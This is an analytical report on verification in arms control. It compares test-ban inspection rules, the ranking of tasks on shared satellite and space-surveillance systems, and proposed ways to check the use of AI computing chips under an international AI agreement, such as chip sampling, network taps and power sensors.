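A state can accuse another for political advantage, and even an honest inspection can expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. The test-ban treaty therefore requires inspection requests to be based on evidence from the monitoring network, national technical means, or both. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections or sit on the Council. It can't impose these penalties merely because the accuser was wrong. This is sensible, since a state that faced punishment for every mistaken suspicion would report only the most obvious cases.

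The right to use national technical means was controversial. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* notes that some negotiators feared states with better intelligence would use this right selectively. The concern is greatest for explosions below 500 tonnes, where the network can contribute little and an inspection request would have to rely more on secret evidence from a few powerful states.

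A current dispute shows how difficult such a case could be. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. An American official put its magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The CTBTO reported two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart and at estimated locations about 60 kilometres apart. Both were far below the level at which it can identify a test, and it said it could not determine the cause from these data alone. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* describes a search of other databases that found no seismic event at the Chinese test site.

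China rejected the charge as a pretext for new American tests, according to Connecticut Public (2026). President Trump had said a few months earlier he had ordered the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis", WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports. His statement gives other governments a reason to question American motives, but it does not show that the accusation is false. An inspection might help settle the matter, but neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty that would allow one.

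Keeping inspections hard to obtain does not prevent dubious accusations, because governments can make them in public without risking a penalty. A formal request would at least require the accuser to present evidence and the accused to respond within days.

How likely a violation must be to justify an inspection depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If a Council member considers an uninvestigated test nine times as harmful as an unfounded inspection, it should vote for any inspection with more than a 10% chance of being justified. If it considers the two equally harmful, it should require more than a 50% chance. An ally of the accused state may demand near certainty, but the evidence from a small event can hardly provide that before anyone has visited the site.

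So far, there is more reason to worry that states will fail to demand inspections than that they will demand them frivolously. The chemical weapons convention lets a challenge inspection go ahead without majority support, yet no state is known to have demanded one since the convention took effect in 1997. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after Syria joined the convention in 2013, but even then members used other kinds of investigation and none demanded a challenge inspection. This suggests that removing the need for a majority is not enough to make governments use this right. It also fits the earlier claim that states hesitate to demand inspections of a country protected by a great power.

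There is much less evidence on blocked demands, since nobody has yet requested an inspection under the test-ban rule. The need for 30 votes could discourage requests, because losing the vote might seem to clear the accused state. Under the chemical rule, an accuser that sits on the Council needs only ten other Council members not to object, and an accuser that does not sit on it needs eleven. That rule would be safer where evidence disappears quickly, provided that the host could protect unrelated secrets and the accuser faced penalties for abuse.

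A government that is not ready to demand an inspection can ask for clarification first, as the test-ban treaty encourages whenever possible. The other state must reply within 48 hours, and neither the question nor the reply needs a vote. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state that asked can take the matter to the Council. Open Nuclear Network (2024) finds that this procedure has received far less attention than the stations and inspections. States also need to practise it, because 48 hours is a short time to explain an explosion at a mine or a secret but legal military experiment.

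## Shared satellites and space surveillance: who sets the order of tasks

Telescopes, camera satellites and most radars observe only where they are pointed, so when several states share one, someone has to decide whose request comes first. A seismic station in the test-ban network doesn't require this choice, because it picks up vibrations from every direction at once.

### One telescope, two jobs

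Suppose a telescope needs one minute to photograph each of the 600 patches that make up the sky, so it can scan the whole sky once in a ten-hour night. If its operators find an unknown satellite and track it for two hours, they miss 120 patches, a fifth of the sky. They learn much more about that satellite, but a second unknown satellite in one of those patches would go undetected until at least the next night.

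Some sensors only scan. A radar fence, for example, sends a fixed, fan-shaped beam upwards and records each satellite that crosses it. It can't turn to follow a satellite that looks suspicious, so other sensors have to track it.

A tasking list settles most conflicts in advance for sensors that can do both jobs. It ranks the objects and specifies how many observations each sensor should take of each one.

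### The American priority list

The US military's Space Surveillance Network detects, tracks and catalogues man-made objects in orbit. Like a treaty inspectorate, it has too few sensors for too many targets, although it was not built to verify a treaty. US Strategic Command's *Space Surveillance Operations* (2004), a secret directive that the government later released with redactions, sets out the network's rules. A control centre sends each site a list of tasks for the following day, and each object on the list has a category from 1 to 5.

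| Category | Examples | Deadline for sending observations of objects near Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | new foreign launches, manoeuvres, satellites about to fall to Earth | 5 minutes |
| 2 | satellites of high interest, American launches, objects whose orbital data are out of date | 1 hour |
| 3, 4 and 5 | dead satellites, rocket bodies, debris | 8 hours |

A second code, a letter, sets how much tracking an object gets. Under the letter A, a radar takes up to 50 observations every time the object passes. Under L, it tracks one pass a day and takes one or three observations, depending on the type of radar. A satellite of high interest may need tracking every hour or two, while once a day can be enough for debris. One satellite tracked every hour takes as many tracking sessions as 24 pieces of debris tracked once a day. The directive treats surplus observations as waste because they use time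 the sensor could have spent on other objects.

An object also moves up the list as its orbital data get older or less accurate. The OPCW's formula similarly raises a chemical plant's score as the time since its last inspection increases. Without such a rule, objects that never seem urgent could drop off the list.

The directive's categories don't settle every conflict. When two objects in category 1 compete, a newly launched foreign satellite near Earth comes before anything in deep space. Sites resolve conflicts between routine objects on their own. But if a top-priority search competes with another category 1 task, the site has to call the control centre, and the officers on duty choose between scanning and tracking.

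The centre also coordinates the search for a lost object. It works out where the object could be, divides that region of space among the sensors and gives each one a time to search its part.

Some sites have to follow these orders more closely than others. USSTRATCOM distinguishes three kinds of site: those that mainly watch space; those under its command that have another main job, such as missile warning; and contributing sites outside its control, such as a group of research telescopes in Hawaii. Contributing sites only have to try to meet the deadlines. The directive also covers RAF Fylingdales in Britain and the Globus II radar in Norway, so allies host sensors that work from an American list.

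Every week, each site reports how much of its tracking followed the list, and the centre tells the site how well it responded. The experiments on shared monitoring suggest that this individual feedback can prevent loafing. A site may ask for extra tasks only after it has finished its assigned ones.

*SSA Sensor Tasking for Improved Orbit Determination and Use of Ground Assets*, a paper from a software company with a planning product to promote, notes that each site still decides for itself when to observe the objects on its ranked list. Two sites may therefore track the same satellite at nearly the same point in its orbit, although observations from different points would give a more accurate result.

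The same weakness appears in a newer American programme that buys observations from companies. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, ranks objects from 0 (most important) to 5 and wants companies to observe those ranked 1 to 3 on every available pass. All the companies receive the same list, and Space Systems Command acknowledges that nobody optimises the tasks across the commercial network.

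### Europe's pooled sensors

The United States has one command that can give orders to most of its sensors, while the European Union has to combine sensors that belong to different governments. The EU's space surveillance partnership, EU SST, began operating in 2016 with five states and grew to 19 in April 2026 (EU SST, 2026). Belgium, Bulgaria, Lithuania and Luxembourg were the latest to join. The other members are Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Spain and Sweden.

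EU SST's members link their national radars and telescopes, and companies sell additional data. By July 2026 the network had about 70 sensors and protected more than 690 satellites from collisions, according to the European Commission's *EU SST celebrates 10 years of operations* (2026). EU SST divides the rest of the work by task.

| Task | Responsible |
|---|---|
| Shared database and future catalogue of objects | Germany |
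| Collision warnings | France and Spain |
| Warnings about objects falling to Earth | Italy |
| Analysis of break-ups in orbit | Italy |
| Contact with users | the EU's space programme agency |

The network follows up on only a small share of what it detects. In the first half of 2021, it detected more than 7,000 close approaches and classed nearly 190 of them, under 3%, as high-interest events. EU SST activates sensors for these events to obtain more accurate data. The workload has since grown. EU SST reports that in 2025 the network detected over 27,000 close approaches and monitored more than 100 objects falling to Earth. Very few events need an emergency response. EU SST activated a special task force three times in the year to April 2025, twice for break-ups and once for a fall to Earth (EU SST, 2025).

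Space surveillance is a public good, so free riding is a natural worry. More than 400 organisations, some of them outside the EU, use the warnings free of charge. But the EU's budget helps to fund the partnership, so even the eight member states that haven't joined contribute something.

National security is a bigger obstacle to sharing. In 2023 the partnership's chair, Pascal Faucher, told SpaceNews that about 95% of the data came from military sensors. A state that shares all its measurements may reveal how small an object its radar can detect and when the radar isn't collecting data. Members therefore share data under an internal policy that protects sensitive information and each partner's security interests. Users receive risk assessments, whereas the test-ban network gives every member state the raw recordings.

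Commercial data should be easier to share, because companies sell their observations instead of guarding them as military secrets. The companies' share of the data rose from 1% to 38% in three years, according to EU Reporter's *What has the EU ever done for the EU space surveillance industry* (2025), and the aim is about half. A common catalogue has progressed more slowly. The partnership expected it to be fully operational in 2024, according to an EU SST presentation from that year, but EU SST's leaflet *EU Space Surveillance and Tracking* (2026) still describes it as a future product.

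The partnership also has an easier task than a treaty inspectorate because its members all want to avoid collisions, and a false alarm wastes only some fuel or a few hours of a satellite operator's work. If the partnership reported that a satellite had broken a treaty, it would be accusing the satellite's owner, who might be one of the partners. Its success is therefore good evidence that states can pool military sensors, but only weak evidence that rivals could agree on where to point them.

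### The satellite agency France proposed

The French government (1978) proposed an international satellite monitoring agency that would support disarmament on behalf of all states, and so would have had to serve rivals. Only the United States and the Soviet Union then had advanced spy satellites, and other countries could not check what either claimed to have seen. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing called for disarmament "under the control of all" in a speech to the United Nations, quoted by Dupuy in *The Structures and the Role of an International Agency*.

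The UN General Assembly asked member states for their views on an international satellite monitoring agency and ordered a study of its technical, legal and financial implications. The experts conducting the study met three times in 1980, and the United Nations published their report as *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency* (1983). According to Peace Magazine's *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations*, the report found that satellites were technically capable of verifying disarmament treaties.

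France wanted to build the agency in three stages. At first it would only interpret images that states supplied, then it would receive data at its own ground stations, and finally it would operate its own satellites. In the first stage, the states that owned the satellites would in practice have set the order of tasks. The agency could have asked for pictures of a missile base, but Washington or Moscow would have decided whether to take them and whether to hand them over.

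With its own satellites, the agency would have had to rank the requests itself. Suppose 150 member states each asked for one picture a day and the satellites could take 100. If the states took turns, each would get two pictures every three days, whether or not it faced an invasion. A council could have put urgent requests first, but its members might then have tried to delay pictures of themselves or their allies. The test-ban treaty's designers later faced a similar problem with inspections.

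The agency was never created, mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union, the two states with the most to contribute, did not want it. Dorn (1987), in *Peacekeeping Satellites*, describes the first reaction in 1978 as enthusiastic but not committed. Support grew among neutral countries such as Sweden and Finland, some NATO members such as Canada, and later the non-aligned states, but few of these countries had satellites to offer. The two superpowers already had their own images and could choose which to publish, so a common agency would have weakened their position without giving them much new information.

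France replied that other countries could build satellites too. In 1981 the head of its space agency, Hubert Curien, suggested that states could pool their resources in a shared observation system, though he spoke partly for himself, according to *European Satellite Surveillance Urged by France's CNES Head* (1981). Hashimoto (1994), in *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, proposed reviving the monitoring agency with both civilian and military satellites. Europe instead built a series of satellites owned by a few allies.

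### Shares or rankings

Helios 1, Europe's first military observation satellite, went into orbit on 7 July 1995. France shared it with Italy and Spain. *Helios*, in the online database ARMSNET, puts Italy's share at 14% and Spain's at 7%, which leaves 79% for France. The partners divided the imaging capacity according to what they had paid.

Italy, Spain, Belgium and Greece each held a 2.5% share in the later Helios 2 satellites, leaving France with 90%. According to eoPortal's *Helios 2*, each partner had its own centre for receiving images, and a daily planning process set the imaging priorities. If the satellites took 80 pictures a day, a partner with 2.5% would be entitled to two, even during a crisis on its border.

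Governments could also trade access to their satellites, which requires no agreement on whose request matters more. Italy and Germany gained access to Helios 2 by giving France access to their own satellites, SpaceNews reported. Their satellites carry radar, which works at night and through cloud, so both sides received something they lacked.

The EU Satellite Centre in Spain, which analyses satellite images for the EU and its members, instead handles requests in ranked order. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2014/401/CFSP* (2014), a committee of the member states gives political guidance on priorities. The High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, then ranks the requests according to tasking guidelines and the resources available. The centre's board, on which the member states sit, regularly reviews the guidelines.

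A ranking can respond to events in a way that fixed shares can't. If a small country faced a crisis, the High Representative could give it most of the centre's attention for a week. But the country would have no guaranteed minimum and would have to trust an official to judge its needs fairly. Such trust is easier in a union whose members already run a common foreign policy. Two rivals would be more likely to insist on fixed shares, because each could check whether it had received its share.

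### Dividing a jointly owned satellite

Shares are hard to apply because pictures are not interchangeable. A satellite passes over a region in minutes and needs time to turn its camera, so taking one picture may rule out several others. The owners also value pictures differently. Lemaître, Verfaillie and Bataille (1999) studied how to choose each day's pictures for a satellite with several owners in *Exploiting a Common Property Resource Under a Fairness Constraint*. They wanted a plan that was physically possible, used the satellite well and gave each owner a share in proportion to its payment. The last two aims conflict, so they offered one method that puts fairness first, one that puts efficiency first, and one that calculates a set of compromises.

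A small example shows the conflict. Suppose two states, A and B, have each paid half the cost of a satellite that can take ten more pictures today, and each has asked for ten. Each of A's pictures is worth 10 points. One of B's is worth 11, and the other nine are worth 9 each. With the satellite to itself, A would get 100 points and B would get 92. The last two columns compare what each state gets with these totals.

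| Pictures for A | Pictures for B | Total value | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 101 | 90% | 12% |
| 8 | 2 | 100 | 80% | 22% |
| 7 | 3 | 99 | 70% | 32% |
| 6 | 4 | 98 | 60% | 41% |
| 5 | 5 | 97 | 50% | 51% |

The plan with the highest total gives B one picture in ten, although B paid half the cost and its other pictures are worth only slightly less than A's. An equal division lowers the total by about 4%, from 101 to 97. The rows between these two plans are compromises.

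The loss from equal division can be much larger. If B's nine lesser pictures were worth 3 points each instead of 9, the best plan would still total 101, but an equal division would total only 73, or 28% less. A would then have good reason to offer B something for its unused turns, such as extra pictures on another day.

Lemaître and his colleagues later studied a real case, Pléiades, a pair of French-built satellites that France, Italy and Spain funded together and that serve military and civilian users. *Fair Sharing of Earth Observing Satellite Resources* (Lemaître, 2015) describes the studies, which they carried out from 2001 to 2004. Every eight hours, the system has to choose which of hundreds of possible pictures to take in the next eight.

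Each owner sets the values of its own pictures, so it could gain by exaggerating them. If B doubled all its values in the example, the plan with the highest total would give B all ten pictures. The researchers therefore proposed dividing an owner's points by the total it could get with the satellite to itself. Doubling every value then leaves the result unchanged, because the divisor doubles too.

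B could still manipulate this rule by requesting fewer pictures. With ten requests, each of its 9-point pictures counts as 9/92, slightly less than A's 10/100, so B still gets only one picture. If B requested only its best five, the divisor would fall to 47 and each 9-point picture would count as 9/47, nearly twice as much as one of A's, so B would get all five. Lemaître lists manipulation among the problems his group studied, and the models of several monitors suggest that no scoring rule is likely to remove it completely.

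The researchers also proposed an egalitarian rule. It divides each owner's result by its financial share and selects the plan in which the lowest of these figures is highest. The Pléiades partners rejected it because they thought it favoured the smaller owners too much.

This could happen in the same example if A had paid 80% and B 20%, and each of B's pictures took as long as three of A's. B could then take only three pictures even if it had the satellite to itself. The egalitarian rule would give B one picture, worth 11 points, and A would lose three pictures worth 30 points in total. B would get 38% of the value it could have had alone, nearly double its 20% share, while A would get 70%, less than its 80% share.

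The partners instead chose a weighted sum, in which each owner's result counts in proportion to its payment. This can favor the larger payer too much. With shares of 80% and 20%, the weighted sum that Lemaître describes would give A all ten pictures, even if B's took no longer than A's. He calls this way of including the financial shares questionable.

Besides using the sum, the Pléiades planners build each plan in three phases: defence, then civilian requests, then routine pictures. The first two phases limit the number of pictures for each owner. In Lemaître's example, the limits are 25, 11 and 5 for defence and 100, 44 and 20 for civilian requests, or about 61%, 27% and 12% in both phases. Such limits stop the largest owner from filling the satellite's time before the others have had their turn.

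For defence pictures, the partners also added a step in which they negotiate or vote on the computer's best plan and several good alternatives. They can also agree on common requests, so that one picture serves several partners, much as one Open Skies flight can serve several countries.

An even simpler method is to give each owner exclusive use of the satellite for certain passes. *Application to Orbit Slot Ownership in Earth Observation Satellite Constellations* (Maqrot, 2022) reports that operators that sell exclusive time usually do so first come, first served. That rewards whoever books early, whatever the pictures are worth to the others. If the owners instead divide the passes by financial share, nobody has to state what a picture is worth, so nobody can gain by exaggerating. This wastes some satellite time, because an owner may find cloud or nothing of interest below during a pass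 that its partner urgently needs. Rivals might accept that waste to avoid telling each other which sites worry them most.

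## Verifying AI computing: where checking effort would go

Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show what its chips are calculating, so an agreement to limit AI would need other ways to check what its parties do. No treaty yet sets such limits, so the evidence on such checks comes from design studies and a few laboratory tests.

Most of these designs focus on compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI systems and the calculation done on them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons. First, training the most advanced systems takes huge amounts of compute, and the amount has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. Second, large groups of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

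An agreement could ban training runs above a certain size and require states to declare every large data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that the threshold can be set in total arithmetic operations, which suits a rule about training runs, or in operations per second, which suits a rule about data centres. In both cases the agreement has to name the types of chip that count.

Inspectors could count chips, measure their power use, record network traffic, or rerun samples of past computation. A chip count shows how much computing a state could do, while power use and traffic give clues about what it is doing. Rerunning a sample can show whether the chips did the work their owner declared.

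### Sampling chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an early plan based on random chip inspections. At random moments, each chip would save a copy of the part of the AI model in its memory, along with a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing it. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The owner would have to produce a training record that explained each hash, so one chip from a forbidden run would be enough to expose the run.

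The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of the owner's chips that the run uses. A run of about 10²⁵ operations, completed in 30 days on Nvidia's H100 chips, would need about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the stock of a company that owned 100,000. If each chip saved a copy every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run would hold at least one copy after a month. Each random check would then have about a 3.6% chance of finding evidence, and about 63 checks a month would give a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit's figure for a whole year is 771 checks for this company and 77,200 for an owner with 10 million chips, which is nearly the same share of the stock.

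Shavit also estimated that monitoring the whole world would take about 232,000 chip checks a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The comparison is encouraging, but the 1,000-chip rate is an assumption. The number of checks also rises as chips get faster, because the same training run then needs fewer chips.

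The calculation applies only to runs at least twice the permitted size, because a copy saved before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation. The plan also required security features that hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 lacked. More recent designs are meant to add monitoring equipment to existing chips.

### Three hundred checks

The sampling arithmetic doesn't depend on Shavit's hardware. Suppose two rivals have each declared 50,000 chips, and one secretly uses 1,000 of its own, or 1% of the combined total, in a forbidden run. With this many chips, the formula for the 100 sites reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of chips in the run and n is the number of checks. The table uses figures from *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) and assumes that every check is reliable.

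| Random checks | Detection probability if 1% of chips took part | If 0.1% took part |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of chips. When two of the 100 sites were in violation, the agency needed 69 inspections for a 90% chance of finding one. If 2% of 100,000 chips were in violation, 114 checks would give the same chance. Sampling therefore suits rules about very large training runs, which must use many chips.

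The rivals also lose almost nothing by planning separately. If each draws 150 chips at random from all 100,000, their lists will usually have no chip in common, and the detection probability falls by only about a hundredth of a percentage point compared with a joint list of 300. In the earlier example with 100 sites, separate planning lowered two monitors' detection probability by four percentage points, because each visited a fifth of the sites and some of their visits overlapped.

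A bigger problem is that the cheating side does not want to find its own violation. If its 150 checks are useless, the other side's 150 have only a 78% chance of finding it. Each side could instead check only the other's chips. The forbidden run takes up 2% of the cheater's 50,000 chips, so 150 checks there bring the chance back to 95%.

### What breaks the result

Undeclared chips reduce the chance of detection the most. If 900 of the 1,000 chips in the forbidden run were undeclared, only 0.1% of the declared chips would have taken part, and 300 checks would have a 26% chance of catching the run. If all 1,000 were undeclared, the chance would drop to zero.

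Pooling chips across companies has a similar effect. Suppose ten companies each owned 100,000 chips and contributed 100 of them to the same run. An inspectorate that made 300 checks at one company would again have a 26% chance of finding the run. Shavit suggests treating all owners as one, which here would mean 3,000 checks across the ten companies.

Checks can also miss forbidden runs. If each check recognised a forbidden run only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of finding it, and it would take about 600 to get back to 95%. More checks help only if the failures are independent. If one method of deception defeats every check, repeating the checks will not expose it.

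False alarms may be harder to tolerate. If 1% of checks on innocent chips produced an alarm, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of producing at least one, the same chance as if 1% of the chips had taken part in a forbidden run. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 3,000 checks to 5%, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 58,000. Cankaya points out that a mismatch might come from cheating, a software error or a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and that a state might pass off real violations as malfunctions. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical errors before they use it and to agree in advance on how to investigate anomalies.

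### Six layers and four tasks

Sampling is only one way to gather evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of high-end chips over several months.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | record what each chip has done | rivals may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
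| Analog sensors | compare power use and similar measurements with declared work | the analysis still has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | let staff report violations confidentially | success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | look for inconsistent accounts | accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | other countries find the evidence hard to verify |

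The study argues that each complete layer could verify compliance on its own, so the layers back each other up. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. But the layers may not be fully independent, since a small, loyal group of accomplices would weaken both whistleblower programmes and interviews. The study also predicts that states could get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress. The other three need less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear.

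Whatever layers a regime uses, it has to complete four tasks:

1. check that declared models and their outputs came from the declared work
2. check that the declared work follows the rules
3. check that known data centres did no undeclared work
4. check that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips

The earlier rule that a regime is only about as good as its weakest part applies to the tasks, because they can't replace each other as layers can. According to the study, the one exception is that a violator might combine small violations of several kinds, such as using some spare capacity in a declared data centre and some in a hidden one.

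### Dividing a budget between tasks

The weakest-task rule directly affects budgets. Suppose that x units of effort give a detection probability of 1 − exp(−x) at known data centres and 1 − exp(−x/4) at hidden ones, which take four times as much effort for the same result. The total budget is 5 units of effort.

| Aim | Effort on known and hidden centres | Detection in known centres | Detection of hidden centres |
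|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | 2.5 and 2.5 | 92% | 46% |
| Highest average detection | 2.1 and 2.9 | 88% | 51% |
| Equal detection | 1 and 4 | 63% | 63% |

Under the first two divisions of effort, a violator that can choose freely will use a hidden data centre, so the regime's actual detection probability is 46% or 51%. The third division raises it to 63%. An inspectorate should therefore keep moving effort to the task with the lowest detection probability until the probabilities are equal, even though it will find fewer violations in the places that are easy to check.

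This advice changes if some violations are less profitable than others. A hidden data centre costs money to build and conceal. Suppose a violator would lose 10 if caught, and would gain 10 from misusing a known data centre but only 5 from a hidden one after paying for it. The deterrence condition then requires a 50% chance of detection at known centres and 33% at hidden ones. The inspectorate could achieve this with about 0.7 units of effort on known centres and 1.6 on hidden ones, less than half its budget in total. Hidden centres would still need more effort than known ones, but about 2.3 times as much instead of 4 times.

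Extra checks don't improve detection in every task. Checking whether a model follows the rules often requires testing what it can do, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the existing tests as limited. If the best test detected 40% of forbidden models and gave the same result each time inspectors repeated it, more inspections would not raise the detection rate for that kind of violation above 40%. The regime would then do better to spend additional money on research into better tests than on another inspection.

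Finding hidden data centres is mostly detective work. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, officials would trace chips through server vendors and their sales networks, interview people who build and maintain data centres, and investigate sites with unusually high power consumption, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants. Under the draft's timetable, they would have found every group of chips more powerful than 1,000 H100s by the tenth day. That is very ambitious, and states can't know beforehand how many sites the search would miss. The factor of four in the example is therefore only an illustration, but a regime would need to estimate the real factor to divide its budget well.

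### Repeating past work on computers each side trusts

Cankaya's design addresses known data centres. It assumes that the inspected party and the verifying side are rival states with excellent hackers, and that neither trusts chips made by the other. It separates the collection of evidence from its analysis:

1. Network taps on the data centre's cables compute hashes of all the data that passes through. They send the verifying side only the hashes, while the inspected party keeps the data.
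2. The inspected party receives a copy of everything the taps send out, so it can confirm that they reveal no secrets.
3. At any later time, the verifying side can choose some of the hashes at random. The inspected party must then bring the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
4. The room holds at least three small groups of computers. The inspected party trusts one, the verifying side trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each group confirms that the data match the hashes, repeats the original calculation and checks whether the work was allowed.
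5. The groups compare their results and release a verdict only if they agree. If they find nothing wrong, the verdict may contain no more than the hashes they checked.

If the inspected party can't produce matching data, it fails the check. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, the parties have to investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. They also investigate if the groups of computers give different results. This protects the scheme against a captured monitor, because a single rigged group isn't enough to hide a violation or incriminate an innocent party. Someone could still use a rigged group to produce deliberate errors, and Cankaya wants the parties to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

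The taps have to satisfy both sides too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both sides observe the same signals through optical splitters, simple parts that divide the light in a fibre, so that neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other. The taps would also rewrite parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages. If an inspected party had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it.

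These taps monitor the link between the data centre and the outside world. They would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but they wouldn't directly prevent the work. Taps inside the building could catch more of this work, but they would have to handle far more data without slowing the chips down. Monitoring is easier when chips only run finished models, because a few hundred chips can form a closed group with little outside traffic. A training run may need one closed group as large as the whole cluster.

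Rivals may refuse to let each other's computers handle their data, even in a sealed room. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* offers three ways to repeat the work. The inspected party can do it inside an enclosure the verifying side controls, or the verifying side can do it inside an enclosure the inspected party controls. The third option is for the inspected party to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data.

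Such proofs take a lot of computing. Cankaya cites a measurement in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. From this, Cankaya estimates that 100 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day from a fleet of 200,000 chips. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifying side could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the day's requests had broken the rules.

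The fleet in the example handles 17 billion requests a day, so even 0.028% of them is nearly 5 million. Sampling can enforce a rule about large-scale use of a model, but it would almost certainly miss a single dangerous request.

### Measured results and engineering estimates

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitoring device on one Nvidia H200 chip. A sensor clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. A program trained on the declared work, without examples of forbidden training, flagged anything different. On the test day, it detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

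At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, but even a rate a hundred times lower would mean 2,700 a day. Current sensors may therefore work best as a cheap way to scan for suspicious chips, whose computations could then be repeated as a check.

The test used one chip and a small model, and no operator adjusted to the detector. It also showed that the monitor depends heavily on the first recording of declared work. When Kimpson left out the periods when the chip was idle, the monitor sounded the alarm almost constantly during idle time, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. But if an operator corrupted the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors can test a monitor on work they know to be training, but this reveals only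 some of the failures. A regime that used such sensors should spend a good part of its effort supervising the first recording.

Two other tests from 2026 used detectors trained on examples of forbidden work. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp used electric current to identify training with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with measurements from the chips. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% in the first test and to 43% in the second against some disguises that were not in the training examples. Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98% with an additional check. These results are promising, but average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a detector would work against a rival that can look for the most effective disguise.

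Repeating past work to check it could make an honest party seem to have lied, because chips round numbers as they calculate, and the same work can give slightly different results if the order of the steps changes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce these rounding differences exactly. Cankaya describes the software as a proof of concept, tested on a model with 4 billion parameters and not yet built for speed.

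The verifying side may also want proof that a chip's memory holds nothing secret. One method is to fill the memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen parts of it. samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes* that engineers have begun to test this on H200 chips.

The main source for the cost of the taps is Cankaya's engineering study, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Stock exchanges already use similar devices, but not where a hostile state controls the building.

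| Part of the system | Tested or in use | Estimated or only a target |
|---|---|---|
| Current sensors | one H200 chip running a small model | performance across a whole data centre |
| Taps on outside links | similar devices in stock exchanges | under 0.01% of the data centre's cost |
| Taps inside the data centre | parts of the technology exist | about 0.2% to 1.5% of its cost |
| Exact repetition of work | one model with 4 billion parameters | speed and cost for the largest models |
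| Wiping memory | first experiments on H200 chips | about 24 hours for a newer GB200 system, or 43 minutes without its disks |
| Cankaya's complete system | no full version yet | under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% |

The last figure is a requirement that Cankaya set for the design, so it isn't evidence of what the system would cost. The estimates for the taps come from more detailed calculations but leave out the physical guarding of each site, which Cankaya considers essential. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

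Security features inside chips could eventually replace some of this equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that current versions are better suited to checking work on a single chip than to checking a training run across a cluster. Rivals would also have to trust the chips' manufacturer, and better software can't solve that problem.

Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot could show how often honest work fails to match when computers repeat it, and so whether inspectors could make 3,000 checks without being overwhelmed by false alarms. A single rack can't show whether the method would work in a hostile country's data centre.

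## Who would watch, decide and raise the alarm in an AI agreement

Even if the technical checks work, someone would have to choose which data centres to check and raise the alarm when a result looks wrong. Several groups have proposed institutions to do this. Their designs can be compared on who scans, who follows up, who sets priorities, who may demand an inspection and who sees the data.

### Five designs

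*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the inspected state the Prover and the checking state the Verifier. In some agreements each state would be both. A Verifier can learn very little from outside about what its rival's chips calculate, so the paper proposes special monitoring hardware in data centres and a "mutually verified" data centre that can run checks on secret data without revealing it.

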